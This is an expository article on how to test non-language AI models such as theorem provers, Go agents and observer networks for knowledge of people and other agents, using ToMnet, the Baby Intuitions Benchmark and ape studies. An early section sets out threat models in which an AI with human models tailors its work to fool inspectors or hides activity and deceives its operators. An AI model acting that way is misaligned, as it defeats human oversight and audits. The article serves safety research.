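# Testing what models without a natural-language interface know about people

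## Why test for knowledge of people, and what a test without words consists of

Researchers usually test what an AI system knows by asking it questions in ordinary language, but some capable systems cannot read or write sentences. These are domain-restricted models, which their developers trained for one field, such as proofs, a game or proteins, and not on general human text. It can still matter a great deal whether such a model has picked up social knowledge, meaning anything it knows about minds and human behaviour. To find out, a tester has to put the question in the model's own format and read the answer from its ordinary output.

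A theorem prover, for instance, takes in a mathematical statement in a formal language such as Lean and puts out a proof that a separate program can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns in Lean by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for success. Provers differ widely in how much human writing they were trained on. Many are language models, including the kind analysed in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), where a second model keeps generating slightly harder statements for the prover to practise on. The agent in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) relies much less on human writing. It starts every proof from the axioms, practises on its own conjectures, and receives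 no human-written problems in training.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, the standard example of a self-play game agent. Its neural network takes in the black and white stones on the board, with the recent history of the position, and outputs a probability for every possible move and one number that estimates the current player's chance of winning. The program began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

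Scientific models work on measurements. A weather model takes temperature, pressure and wind at points on a grid and predicts the same quantities for a later hour. A protein-structure model takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the positions of its atoms.

### The case for AI that does not model people, and the case against

In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the reasons for wanting such systems. They use "human model" to mean any learned model of human preferences, approval, thinking or behaviour. They were considering future systems with very general abilities, and two of their arguments are directly relevant to testing.

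One reason to test a model for knowledge of people is that such knowledge can make audits less reliable. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before they build anything. They can only judge whether it looks good to them. If the AI knows about transport and nothing about its inspectors, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of the inspectors, it may have tailored the design to win their approval. As a made-up example, say that half of the AI's designs are good, and that inspectors pass 45 of every 50 good designs and 10 of every 50 bad ones. A design that passes is then good about 82% of the time (45 out of 55). If the AI instead tailors every design to the inspectors' tastes so that all of them pass, the inspection gives no information about quality, and a design that passes is good only 50% of the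 time.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material. They concede that leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem, because engineers who keep rejecting and repairing systems until one passes will also select, though more weakly, for systems that fool them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a related concern about regulators. An independent testing body could use detailed models of human thinking to build simulated safety tests, but only while developers lack those models and so cannot prepare their systems for the tests.

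The other argument is that a good psychological model could help an AI system that goes wrong to hide its activity, break into computers or deceive its operators, because the system could infer what mistakes people make and what they overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a faulty system whose goals refer to people can fail in worse ways than one whose goals are abstract. In their toy example, a programming error flips the sign of the objective, so the system pursues the opposite of what its builders intended. The result is much less disastrous if the objective was solving puzzles than if it was human welfare.

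The main reply to the essay was about oversight. People can supervise an AI by its results alone, such as whether a proof checks or a game is won, and this feedback carries little information about the person who gives it. But people may also want to judge how the system reaches its results, so they can catch bad reasoning before it does harm. Nobody has a standard for good reasoning that is free of human habits, so these judgments contain a lot of information about the judges, and a system that learns from them will absorb some of it. Avoiding human models may therefore mean giving up this kind of supervision. Developers would then have to let the system discover how to reason through a long search of its own, and they might not understand the result. Whether this risk looks larger than the risk of a system that models people depends mostly on how well one expects supervision to work.

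Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to say how a system that only proves theorems would lead to a better future, or how to specify a useful task exactly without drawing on what people want. The protection also may not last, because a system far more able than people, with goals of its own, would have reason to study the people around it and might learn quickly. A test that finds no social knowledge today therefore doesn't show that the system will still lack it later.

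The debate also produced a reason for caution that the essay lacks, and it is probably the best one for testing. Inspectors might be able to tell a system that reasons about physics from one that reasons about people, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a system models people in order to help them or to manipulate them. If so, developers should watch for whether a system has any social knowledge at all, and they can keep such knowledge out only if they have some way of checking for it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a proposal called STEM AI, in which developers train a model purely on science, engineering and mathematics problems and rely on transparency tools, which look inside the model, to make sure that it is not reasoning about anything else. Tests of behaviour are another way to check, and they need no access to the model's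 internals.

A developer also cannot assume that a model lacks social knowledge because its subject matter is abstract. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even puzzles carry information about the people who set them. A prover's training on competition problems includes evidence of what problem-setters find elegant and how hard they like their questions to be. A prover that invents its own conjectures receives much less of this information, though people chose its axioms. A system that takes no actions may still model people. Scientist AI, a design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it, but it has to model people because it treats what they say as evidence that may be false or dishonest.

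Training without human text now has commercial backing too. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that David Silver of the AlphaGo Zero team launched, raised $1.1 billion to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. Its systems are meant to learn this way instead of training on massive text datasets, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. The motive is capability, not safety, but if the plan works, someone will want to know what the resulting systems have learned about people.

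### Three kinds of social knowledge

"Knows about people" covers at least three things, and a model can have any one of them without the other two.

One kind of knowledge concerns how agents in general act on what they have seen. An agent that did not see the food move will look for it in the old place, whether the agent is a child, a crow or a program. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind: attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predicting their actions from them. A model could acquire it without any contact with humans. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes an environment called symmetric machine theory of mind, in which artificial agents learn by reinforcement alongside one another and those that gain theory of mind succeed more often. Such an environment need not refer to humans. This knowledge still matters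 for safety, because a system that understands agents in general has part of what it needs to mislead a particular agent.

A model can also know how humans behave in its own domain. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict strong human players' moves from records of their games. It learned a good deal about how people play Go but nothing about their languages or customs. It also had little opportunity to learn about false beliefs, because both players see the whole board.

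Large language models know a great deal about human culture and language, but this does not guarantee other kinds of knowledge about people. Cuzzolin cites work by Ullman in which language models failed theory-of-mind problems after trivial changes to the wording. Earlier benchmarks had only checked for right answers, but *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model had a causal model of mental states and behaviour, which theory of mind implies. It found that GPT-4o, which could discuss beliefs fluently in English, lacked a coherent account of how beliefs lead to actions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the finding may not carry over to later models.

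The distinction affects how to interpret a test result. A prover that solves a puzzle about who saw what may have the general kind of knowledge without representing that humans exist. A weather model may have learned that air pollution falls at weekends without representing anyone's beliefs.

### Encoding, response, score, comparison

Psychologists have long had to test subjects who cannot use language, and *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) briefly describes their methods. In one common type of test, people read a passage about some characters and then say what the characters think or feel. For infants and animals, psychologists developed first-person tests that do not depend on language. Tests for domain-restricted models must also work without language, and each has four parts.

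The encoding is the situation rewritten as input that the model already accepts. For a Go program, no rewriting may be needed, since a position from a game between two professionals is ordinary input. For a prover, someone has to write formulas stating who was in the room and what each person saw, and those formulas may give the prover the rules that the test was supposed to look for.

The response is whatever the model normally puts out: move probabilities, a proof or a failure to find one, a forecast.

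The score turns many responses into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's top choice matched what happened. A better one, where the model puts out probabilities, rests on surprise. The surprise of an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and its unit is the bit:

surprise = −log₂(p)

An outcome that the model called certain has a surprise of 0 bits, one at probability one half has 1 bit, one at a quarter has 2 bits, and one that the model called impossible has infinite surprise. Log loss is the average surprise over a set of outcomes, and lower is better. (The total over a sequence, the code length, is nearly the number of bits needed to store the sequence with the model's help.)

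Suppose a player must go left or right in each of ten games and goes left in eight. Three predictors give the same forecast every time.

| Predictor | Probability of "left" | Surprise at "left" | Surprise at "right" | Log loss over ten games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Measured | 0.80 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 1.34 bits |

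The measured and the overconfident predictor both favour "left" in every game, so both are 80% accurate. Their log losses differ, and the overconfident one does worse than a predictor that gives each option equal probability. A fixed forecast like these has the lowest log loss when it matches the true frequency. Testers like log loss because a model cannot improve its expected score by giving probabilities that are more or less certain than the facts support.

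A score is meaningful only when compared with a reference. A log loss of 0.72 bits shows knowledge of the player only if a predictor without that knowledge does worse. The most important reference is the domain baseline, a predictor with knowledge of the field but not of people. If "left" is the better move, a strong program will predict it for any player, and a baseline with knowledge of the game might also reach 0.72. The test would then have detected knowledge of the game. Testers also need other references, such as a control model with the same architecture but without the training suspected of providing knowledge of people.

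### The tests that exist

A 2017 experiment by Silver and colleagues had all four parts, though its aim was to compare two ways of learning Go. The encoding was a set of positions from professional games, and the response was the network's move probabilities. The score was the percentage of positions in which the network's most probable move was the one the professional had played. The comparison was a network that had learned from human games. It predicted the professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, although AlphaGo Zero played much better. According to the blog post *A ceiling for human expertise*, the published chart shows that AlphaGo Zero matched the professionals on about 50% of moves at best.

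Matching half of the professionals' moves doesn't show that the self-taught network, trained without human games, knows anything about them. Professionals often play the best move on the board, and a program that finds the best move will agree with them. The self-taught network is itself close to a domain baseline, so the margin by which the human-trained network exceeds it is more informative. The score also ignores how much probability the network gave to the professional's move when that move was not its first choice. Log loss would use that information, but Silver and colleagues trained the network's probabilities to match the results of its own search for strong moves, so a high loss on a human move may mean only that the network rates the move as bad.

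AlphaGo Zero was trained without human data, but its makers were not trying to keep out knowledge of people. Searches of the web and of preprints found no published study that runs this kind of test on a system intended to be free of human models. The nearest experiments tried to keep other kinds of knowledge out of language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed documents with knowledge relevant to biological threats from a training set, then used public benchmarks to check whether the model lacked that knowledge and kept the rest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered out text about AI with a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. In both cases, researchers could question the finished model in English.

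Most of the evidence on models without language therefore comes from people with other goals, such as a stronger game program, a better partner for human players or a smaller file. They chose their comparisons to suit those goals and often left out a domain baseline.

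## Scoring a model's predictions of another agent's actions

Infants cannot tell a researcher what they think another person will do, so psychologists watch their eyes. Infants tend to look longer at events that break their expectations, and they sometimes glance ahead to the spot where they expect someone to go. A tester can read a model's predictions in much the same way, by showing the model an agent in action and recording how much probability it gave to what the agent did next. This is an observer task, in which the model watches another agent and predicts its behaviour but takes no action itself. (Animal researchers also make subjects compete with a rival for food, but that tests the subject's own choices.)

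### Looking tests and the Sally-Anne story

Many of these tests go back to a story about two characters, retold in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Sally puts her toy in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the toy to a box. When Sally comes back, the researcher asks a child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket. This is a false-belief task, because the answer depends on Sally's mistaken belief and not on where the toy is. If Sally had watched the move, a child could answer correctly just by pointing at the toy, so the answer wouldn't show whether the child understands other minds.

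The researcher also asks where the toy is now and where it was at the start, to check that the child followed the story. A machine version needs similar checks. Children begin to understand at around three or four that beliefs can be false, and this ability becomes fully stable only at five or six.

Researchers tested younger children without asking them questions. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a classic experiment that Woodward published in 1998. Infants of five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach to the left for a ball and ignore a bear on the right. The experimenter then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, although the leftward reach looked more like what they had seen before. They seem to have expected the hand to reach for the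 same toy rather than to the same place. Psychologists call this design violation of expectation.

Other experiments record where a subject looks before the agent moves. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) cite experiments of both types as evidence that infants and apes can represent others as holding false beliefs. They modelled their test of a neural network on these experiments.

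The evidence about infants has since weakened. A 2007 eye-tracking study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra became a standard reference for the claim that two-year-olds understand false beliefs. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju, & Csibra (2007)* (Hernik, Kampis and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with the original stimuli and procedure on 160 children aged 24 to 26 months, and its team included two of the original researchers. It concluded that the method does not reliably get children to predict an action at all, so it cannot measure whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs, and it left that question open.

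Other measures have also had replication problems. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested four on 66 two-year-olds, and the results based on looking ahead and on spontaneous interaction with an adult did not replicate. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a handful of laboratories had produced most of the positive data, and that independent teams had failed to reproduce findings from each measure.

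The kind of mental state a test is about may matter. Tracking what someone has seen or knows is simpler than tracking a belief that may be false. *A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies* found that the replicable evidence comes largely from tests about knowledge. That evidence is mixed for small children. In a study across many laboratories, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), 703 adults looked ahead differently depending on whether an agent knew something. The 521 toddlers did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to an agent's goal.

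Some causes of unreliable infant data don't affect machines. A model doesn't get bored, and a tester can run it on thousands of cases and read its probabilities directly. But a high surprise score, like an infant's long look, can mean that the picture was unusual rather than that an agent did something unexpected. The infant results also can't establish that a wordless false-belief task measures what its designers intended, so a machine version needs its own controls to show that it does.

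### ToMnet: predicting an agent that missed a change

Rabinowitz and colleagues, then at DeepMind and Google Brain, built ToMnet, a network that takes as input the movements of agents around a small grid with walls. The grid holds four coloured objects and a star. An agent gets the most reward if it reaches the star first and then takes its preferred object. Taking any object before the star ends the episode.

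The agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. In the main experiment, each sees only the 5×5 block of squares centered on it and has a memory of what it saw earlier.

The experimenters needed these agents to be wrong sometimes, so when an agent steps on the star, the four objects instantly trade places with probability 0.1. If this happens out of the agent's view, it perceives no change and heads to where it remembers its object being.

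Unlike the agents, ToMnet receives the whole grid, including every swap. It does not receive an agent's preferences, rewards or internal workings. It first encodes four past episodes of one agent as a list of numbers that describes the agent's character, then encodes the current episode so far as a second list that represents the agent's present state of mind. From the two lists and the current grid, it outputs a probability for each possible next action. The experimenters trained it on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others.

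For their version of the Sally-Anne test, the experimenters made an agent walk a fixed route. It passed the blue object, which it preferred, went on to the star, and would then normally turn back. At the star, the objects either swapped or stayed put. When the route was short, the agent could still see the blue object's original square from the star. When it was longer, the agent could not. The measure is the relative drop in the probability of turning back:

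drop = [P(back, no swap) − P(back, swap)] / P(back, no swap)

For example, an agent might turn back with probability 0.8 if there is no swap. If it sees a swap and the probability falls to 0.2, the drop is 75%. If the swap happens out of sight, the probability stays at 0.8 and the drop is 0%. These numbers are made up, but the real agents showed a large drop for swaps up to two squares away and none for swaps farther away. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern. An observer that assumed agents know where everything is would have predicted a large drop at every distance.

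Unlike researchers who study infants, the experimenters could run the same agent from the same position with and without a swap and read off its true action probabilities, which gave them an exact target for each prediction. They repeated the test in randomly generated mazes and measured how far apart the two sets of action probabilities were. Swaps that the agents could not see did not change their next steps. ToMnet predicted that such swaps would matter less than visible ones, but it did not learn a sharp limit at two squares and predicted that swaps further away would have some effect. Over a longer stretch, it rightly predicted that agents would correct their course after a swap they had missed.

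The experimenters also trained a ToMnet on episodes without swaps and found qualitatively the same pattern. Its training data included no agents acting on an outdated memory, so it cannot have memorised what agents do in that situation. It presumably learned from ordinary episodes that an agent's behaviour depends on what the agent has seen.

A simpler possible explanation of the basic result is that the observer learned only that objects more than a couple of squares away don't affect an agent's next move. An experiment with ToMnet trained on a mixture of agents with different fields of view partly addresses this. ToMnet predicted that agents with a 9×9 view would react to more distant changes than agents with a 3×3 view, and it had to infer each agent's range from past behaviour alone. One fixed distance rule can't produce that, but a rule with a different distance for each agent could.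 Only the size of the window limits what these agents see, so the experiment can't distinguish such a rule from an understanding of sight. A better test would use a wall to hide the swap from a nearby agent.

Mao and colleagues report Jara-Ettinger's objection that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant, equivalent to about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for six months. ToMnet was tested on new agents but in the same kind of environment, and Gandhi and colleagues object that because the training and test episodes came from the same distribution, the results show little about how far its knowledge generalises.

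The experimenters later trained ToMnet to predict an agent's beliefs as well as its actions. They had each agent report where it thought each object was and used the reports as training labels. They doubt that the method will scale, because outside a simulation nobody has such direct access to another agent's beliefs.

### A robot that cannot see the food

Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021), in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, tested whether a neural network could predict a physical robot's behaviour from camera images alone. The robot drives toward green circles, which stand for food. The network receives a 64×64-pixel image from an overhead camera and draws how the scene will end, showing the robot's path as a dark smear and erasing any eaten food. A prediction counts as a success if the path ends within one robot's width of the right place. Across four programmed behaviours,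 the network succeeded 98.5% of the time, although for three of them its input already included the first half of the path.

The false-belief test used a robot that always drives to the nearest food it can see. A red box sometimes hides the nearest food, and the robot then goes to food further away. Observer models trained only on scenes where the robot could see the nearest food predicted its behavior correctly in 97.3% of such scenes, but in only 56.8% of scenes where the box hid that food. When half of the training scenes had hidden food, success on hidden-food scenes rose to 100%.

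The observer therefore learned that the robot's view matters only when the training data included cases where that view affected the robot's behavior. ToMnet did not need such data about swaps, but the agents it trained on had limited sight in every episode, so its training data already showed the effects of partial vision. Chen and colleagues' first observer was trained only on a robot that behaved as if it knew where all the food was.

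The name of the test overstates what it measures. The robot doesn't know about the hidden food, so the test is about knowledge and ignorance rather than mistaken belief. And since the observer has to predict only where the robot will go, it could succeed by learning a rule about pictures, that the robot won't go to a circle if a box is between them. Chen and colleagues found that moving the box changed the prediction accordingly, but the picture rule would produce the same result. The predictions were also sensitive to colour, and they broke down when the experimenters shifted the colours of the food and the box 60% of the way toward each other.

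### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues designed their benchmark to test whether a model's expectations about agents carry over to new situations. Simple shapes move around a grid in short videos. An episode begins with eight familiarisation trials, which show how an agent behaves, and continues with one test trial that has alternative endings. There are five sets of tasks:

- **Preference.** An agent keeps choosing one of two objects, which then change places. It should still go for the same object.
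- **Multi-agent.** A new agent appears, and the first agent's preference should say nothing about it.
- **Inaccessible goals.** Barriers enclose the preferred object, so it is no surprise if the agent takes the other one.
- **Efficiency.** An agent that took the shortest path around an obstacle should take the shortest path after the obstacle moves or disappears. An agent that took needless detours from the start supports no such expectation.
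- **Instrumental actions.** An agent fetches a key to remove a barrier around its goal. It should leave the key alone if no barrier is in the way.

All of these concern goals, preferences and means. None involves a false belief, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest tests of perception and belief as a natural extension.

The score compares a model's surprise at the two endings of an episode. The model makes a prediction at every step of each ending, and its surprise at that ending is its largest error on any one step. The model gets the pair right if it is more surprised by the unexpected ending, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Gandhi and colleagues measured the error in the predicted picture or movement, but for a model that outputs probabilities, the error can be measured in bits.

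Suppose an agent has gone left to a red object eight times and ignored a blue one on the right. The objects then swap places. Going right to red is now the expected ending, and going left to blue is the unexpected one. The table compares three made-up observers at the step where the agent turns, in a scene where the blue object is nearer.

| Observer | Probability of right, to red | Probability of left, to blue | Surprise at expected ending | Surprise at unexpected ending | Pair |
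|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the object | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | right |
| Follows the place | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.32 bits | 0.32 bits | wrong |
| Picks the nearer object | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.74 bits | 0.51 bits | wrong |

The observer that follows the object has a paired score of 2.32 − 0.32 = 2 bits in favour of the right ending. Counting correct pairs discards this margin. An observer that gave 0.51 to the expected ending and 0.49 to the other in every episode would get 100% of pairs correct with a margin of 0.06 bits, so a tester should report the margins too.

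### How the endings themselves can produce a score

The observer that picks the nearer object does not use preferences, but it is wrong only when the blue object is nearer. If the preferred object were nearer in 80% of the episodes, this observer would score 80%, well above chance.

Path length can also decide the result when surprise is summed over the steps. Suppose every ordinary step has a probability of 0.8, or 0.32 bits of surprise, and the unexpected ending has one odd step with a probability of 0.1 and two ordinary ones. Its total surprise is about 4.0 bits. An expected ending of fifteen ordinary steps totals 4.8 bits, so it is scored as more surprising than the unexpected one. Using only the most surprising step avoids this problem, giving 3.3 bits for the unexpected ending and 0.32 for the expected one. Gandhi and colleagues also tried alternatives such as averaging over the steps,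 which gave consistently lower scores.

A test designer can make superficial features favour the wrong answer. In the preference task, the unexpected ending repeats the path from the familiarisation trials, so a model that responds only to visual novelty assigns more surprise to the expected ending and scores below 50%. The designer can then identify the model's shortcut from its below-chance score.

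Another remedy is to keep the agent's final movement the same and vary only what it knew. For a false-belief test, the tester could show an agent going to an object's old location, once when it had seen the object move and once when it had not. If an observer gives this action a probability of 0.15 when the agent saw the move and 0.75 when it did not, its surprise is 2.74 bits and 0.42 bits, a difference of 2.32 bits. An observer that always predicts a trip to the object's true location, or always to its old one, gives the action the same probability both times and scores zero. These two observers can serve as the domain baselines for this task.

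### Scores of neural networks, a Bayesian model and infants

Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks on tens of thousands of background episodes, which had simpler scenes than the test and only expected endings. Two predict the agent's next move. One of these processes the familiarisation trials with a feed-forward network, and the other uses a recurrent network, which reads the trials as a sequence. The third is also recurrent and predicts the next video frame.

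*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) then tested a model that contains an explicit theory of agents. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right and also splits the efficiency and instrumental sets into their parts.

| Task | Frame predictor, recurrent | Move predictor, recurrent | Move predictor, feed-forward | Bayesian model |
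|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 47.6 | 48.3 | 26.3 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 50.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goals | 74.0 | 81.6 | 76.9 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency, average | 83.1 | 82.5 | 88.8 | 96.0 |
| – same path as before, now a detour | 99.2 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| – detour of equal duration | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
| – efficient or inefficient agent | 50.1 | 56.5 | 73.8 | 96.6 |
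| Instrumental actions, average | 79.9 | 77.9 | 67.0 | 98.5 |
| – no barrier | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| – barrier that blocks nothing | 77.0 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 97.0 |
| – barrier around the goal | 62.9 | 56.8 | 47.1 | 99.7 |

The neural networks' average scores on efficiency look respectable but are misleading. A rule that predicts every agent will take the shortest path, whatever it did before, would get nearly all pairs right in the first two efficiency tests. It would get half of them right in the third, where the endings differ only in whether the agent had been efficient earlier. Its average would be about 83%, which is what the two recurrent networks scored.

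The results on the instrumental tasks have a similar explanation. The networks mostly predicted that the agent would go straight to the object, which is correct when there is no barrier but wrong when the agent has to fetch the key first.

On the preference task, the recurrent networks scored at chance, and in about 70% of trials they predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. The feed-forward network scored 26.3% because it had learned that the agent prefers a particular location. Gandhi and colleagues found these failures striking because the background training had included episodes in which agents consistently chose the same object. But the objects in those episodes were right next to the agent, and the networks did not transfer what they had learned to scenes where the agent had to travel to an object.

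The Bayesian model works quite differently. It assumes that each agent has a probability of choosing each object and a level of efficiency, written β, and it estimates both from the familiarisation trials. For a given goal, it calculates the cost of reaching the goal by way of each possible move. The probability of a move *a* in a situation *s* is then

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

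where Q is minus the cost and the sum runs over all available moves. If one move leads to the goal at a cost of 3 steps and the only other at a cost of 5, an agent with β = 0 picks either with equal probability. With β = 1, it takes the shorter way 88% of the time, and with β = 3 almost always.

The model estimates an agent's preferences by counting its choices. It starts with one imaginary choice per object, which gives even odds, so after eight choices of red the probability of red in the next trial is 0.9. The surprise score depends partly on how much this probability changes over the test trial. If the agent goes to red, the probability of red rises from 0.9 to nearly 1. If it goes to blue, the probability falls from 0.9 to nearly 0. When a new agent appears, the model returns to its starting odds so that it doesn't attribute one agent's preferences to another. It also drops objects that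 the agent can't reach and rescales the remaining probabilities.

This model is in effect a positive control, meaning a model known to hold the knowledge being tested, so its near-perfect scores show that the benchmark can detect that knowledge. The researchers wrote the knowledge into the model, guided by findings about infants. They also gave it the positions of objects directly, so it didn't have to extract them from video, and tuned its plausibility ratings on synthetic episodes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Bayesian methods learn about agents better than neural networks do.

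*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) compared 11-month-olds' looking times on the benchmark's tasks with the surprise of neural networks. The infants expected agents' actions to be directed towards objects. The networks showed no evidence of understanding the motives behind the actions, according to an account by the Association of American Universities.

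In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, Hein and Diepold found that a video transformer, a newer architecture that attends to all parts of a clip at once, matched infants more closely than the recurrent networks had. An analysis of its errors still exposed flaws in how it reached its answers. When shortcuts account for so much of the total score, a better match is weak evidence, so error analysis is worthwhile.

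The related benchmark AGENT, published by Shu and colleagues in 2021, also tests whether models expect agents to have objects as goals and to move toward them efficiently. Its designers checked it against adults' judgements. Gandhi and colleagues note that AGENT lacks tasks with several agents, unreachable goals, instrumental actions or irrational agents, and that its test scenes differ relatively little from its training scenes. Probably for that reason, a network that predicts moves did better on AGENT than on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. On both benchmarks, a Bayesian planning model generalised more like people than neural networks with little built-in structure did.

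### Artificial agents are the only agents these observers knew

None of these observers learned from people. ToMnet watched neural networks that had learned to collect coloured objects, Chen and colleagues' observer watched a robot that followed a few fixed rules, and the benchmark's networks watched scripted shapes. A good score therefore shows knowledge of how agents in general act, not of how humans behave. Nothing in these training sets would teach a model to expect that Sally might suspect Anne of moving the toy, or forget where she left it.

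A model's agreement with infants shows that the two form similar expectations about moving shapes, but both are still predicting shapes.

Researchers trained these networks as observers, on episodes much like those in the test. Testing a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, instead measures what it had already learned.

Even when the agents are artificial, what a model learns about them is partly specific to the population it was trained on. In a simpler experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained separate ToMnets on different populations of agents with fixed random habits. In one population, each agent repeated nearly the same move every time, while in another the agents' moves varied much more. Each ToMnet predicted the actions of new agents from its own population better than those of agents from a different one, although all the agents moved in the same kind of grid and had the same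 five actions.

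## Scoring the choices of a game agent that faces a misinformed opponent

Most game agents output their own moves and no prediction of anyone else's. A tester can still test what such an agent knows about others by giving it a player task, in which the best move depends on what an opponent believes. Researchers who study apes designed wordless tasks of this kind, and tests for machines copy their design closely.

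### Chimpanzees competing for fruit

A dominant chimpanzee takes almost any food that it can see and reach. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, used this to test whether a subordinate keeps track of what its rival can see. (Conspecifics are members of the same species.) They made the two compete over two pieces of food, and the subordinate often succeeded when only the subordinate could see one of the pieces. It might have watched which way the dominant was heading and gone the other way, so the researchers sometimes gave it a small head start to make it choose before the dominant came in.

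*Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) tested whether a subordinate chimpanzee takes into account what a dominant rival saw earlier. An experimenter placed one piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth bags, which hid it from the dominant. The subordinate watched every step, but the dominant could watch only when its door was ajar. In the uninformed condition, the door stayed shut while the experimenter hid the fruit. In the misinformed condition, the dominant saw the fruit go behind one bag, then the door closed and the experimenter moved the fruit behind the other. Each condition had a control in which the dominant saw everything.

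In all four conditions, the subordinate faced the same scene when it made its choice: two bags, a piece of fruit and a closed door. The conditions differed only in what had happened earlier. The nine subordinates got more of the fruit when the dominant had not seen it being hidden or moved. In each comparison, eight of the nine differed in the predicted direction and the ninth showed no difference. When the dominant knew where the fruit was, subordinates sometimes stayed in their own cage for the full 30 seconds. Their results did not change over four sessions, so they probably did not learn the answer during the experiment.

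In another experiment, a dominant watched the fruit being hidden, and the researchers then replaced it with one that had seen nothing. Subordinates got more fruit when they faced the newcomer, although the fruit had been hidden in the same way.

Subordinate chimpanzees did worse with two pieces of fruit. When the dominant had seen the experimenter hide only one piece, subordinates showed no reliable preference for the one it had not seen hidden. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the changed nature of the competition rather than to a lack of social understanding.

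The chimpanzee results are weaker on false beliefs than on ignorance. A misinformed rival should go to the wrong bag, while an uninformed one might find the fruit by chance, so an animal that understood false beliefs could take more risks against the misinformed rival. According to The Open University's summary of the 2001 experiments, the chimpanzees distinguished informed rivals from uninformed ones, but not uninformed from misinformed. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Call and Tomasello's later conclusion that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense but probably don't understand false beliefs.

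### A belief or a rule about behaviour

Even the broad conclusion is disputed. The philosopher Derek Penn and the psychologist Daniel Povinelli argued in 2007 that these experiments cannot detect theory of mind, as Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues recount in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (2022). A subordinate could follow a rule such as "if her eyes were on that food, go somewhere else", using only what it can observe and without any idea of what the rival knows. Similarly, scrub-jays move their hidden food if a competitor watched them hide it, but a jay needs only to remember that a particular bird's head pointed at a particular spot.

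Experimenters can rule out a particular rule of this kind, such as the "evil eye" rule, by which a subordinate avoids any food that a dominant has looked at. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a test of it by Kaminski and colleagues, in which two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets. Both had seen food go into one bucket, and only the subject had seen food go into another. When the competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight, the food that both knew about was probably gone, and subjects avoided that bucket. When the subject chose first, either baited bucket was a sensible choice. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* interprets the result as ruling out the evil eye rule, because the competitor had looked at the same food in both cases.

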